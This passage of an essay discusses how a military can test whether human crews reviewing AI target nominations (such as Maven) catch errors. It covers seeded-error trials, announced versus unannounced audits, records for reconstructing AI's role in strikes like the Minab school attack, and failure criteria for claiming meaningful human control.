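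Refusals also need rechecking. Otherwise the unit never learns how many real launchers it let go, or whether the officer who refuses most often is reviewing well or badly. Boardman and McNeish also want these reviews to continue throughout a system's life, particularly after developers retrain a model. The new version may make mistakes that crews have never practised catching.

### Rare errors and crews who expect a test

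In the trial above, 15 per cent of the cases contained an error. That is probably a much higher rate than reviewers will meet in the field, since organisations generally adopt only AI that performs very well, as *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out. But a trial with one error in every 200 nominations would need 6,000 nominations to produce 30 errors. Errors in the field may also be more common than one in 200. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven identifies roughly 60 per cent of objects correctly, though an identification goes through other staff and checks before it can become a nomination.

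A unit can make the test more realistic by adding one seeded error a day to its ordinary work. At 80 nominations a day, it would have 30 results in a month without making errors common. The system must make it impossible to assign a weapon to a seeded target, and the evaluator should not seed errors in urgent cases. Reviewers may start to treat anything odd as "probably a test" and refuse it without telling anyone, so the unit should require them to report every suspected error.

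Crews who know an evaluator is watching will probably check more carefully. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, plants one known error and compares a neutral condition with one that announces an audit. A military could run the same comparison with its crews. If they catch 27 of 30 planted errors during an announced test and 18 of 30 on ordinary shifts, the commander should plan on the ordinary-shift figure. The military can fairly tell crews that it plants errors, as long as nobody tells them when.

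Even an unannounced test leaves out some of the fear and pressure of a real attack. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the wider field for relying on mostly artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A good trial result is therefore better evidence that crews can catch errors than that they will catch them in a real attack. A bad result is more informative, because people who miss errors in a calm exercise are unlikely to do better in combat.

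Secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing most of these figures. An inspector general or a legislative committee with security clearance could choose the seeded errors, watch the trial and publish how many the crews caught. The kinds of error the crews missed should stay secret, because an enemy could exploit them. If the commander whose promotion depends on the result chooses the errors, the published rate will be weak evidence that crews can catch mistakes.

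### Finding out afterwards whether AI contributed

An audit can't assess the software's influence if nobody recorded its use. On 2 February 2024, American aircraft carried out more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). The military later accepted that strikes in Iraq that February had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about his case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

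The Minab strike raises the same difficulty. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that in October, while the Pentagon's inquiry remained unpublished, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Petraeus may well be right, but a human final decision wouldn't show what part the software played. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site.

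Investigators could test whether such a recommendation changes people's decisions if they had records of the software version, the data it used, what it displayed and what each person opened. They could disguise the location and give the file to 40 crews who had no part in the strike, half with the recommendation and half without. If 18 of 20 crews approved the attack with the recommendation and 8 of 20 approved it without, the software probably makes people more likely to make this mistake. The experiment still couldn't prove what the original crew was thinking.

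Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge that their original score doesn't work for a single event because it needs many decisions, and they propose two substitutes. The first compares a person's final assessment with those she would have reached from her own information alone and from the machine's alone. The judge-first workflow already records something close to all three. If the officer first records a 20 per cent chance of a launcher, the software gives 91 per cent and she ends at 80, her own information accounts for about a fifth of the result.

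The second substitute is a score for how reasonable her action was, given what she knew. It is 100 per cent if she chose the best available action and falls as her choice gets worse. But investigators have to put numbers on lives and military gains, and the score depends on the scale they use. An action one unit worse than the best scores 37 per cent, but if the unit is halved, the same loss counts as two units and scores 14 per cent. It would therefore be risky to discipline anyone based on this score.

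### Findings that should count as failure

The evaluator and the commander should agree on the limits before the trial, while neither knows the result. Any of these findings should stop a force from claiming that its extra time gives people real control:

- Crews miss too many seeded errors, and the longer window doesn't improve their catch rate.
- The catch rate rises only because crews refuse more of everything.
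- Crews catch errors in announced tests and miss them on ordinary shifts.
- Reviewers regularly approve attacks without opening evidence that could have changed the decision.
- Somebody notices an error, but the attack goes ahead because that person can't stop it or the order to abort arrives too late.
- The force can't reconstruct what the software recommended and what the reviewer saw.
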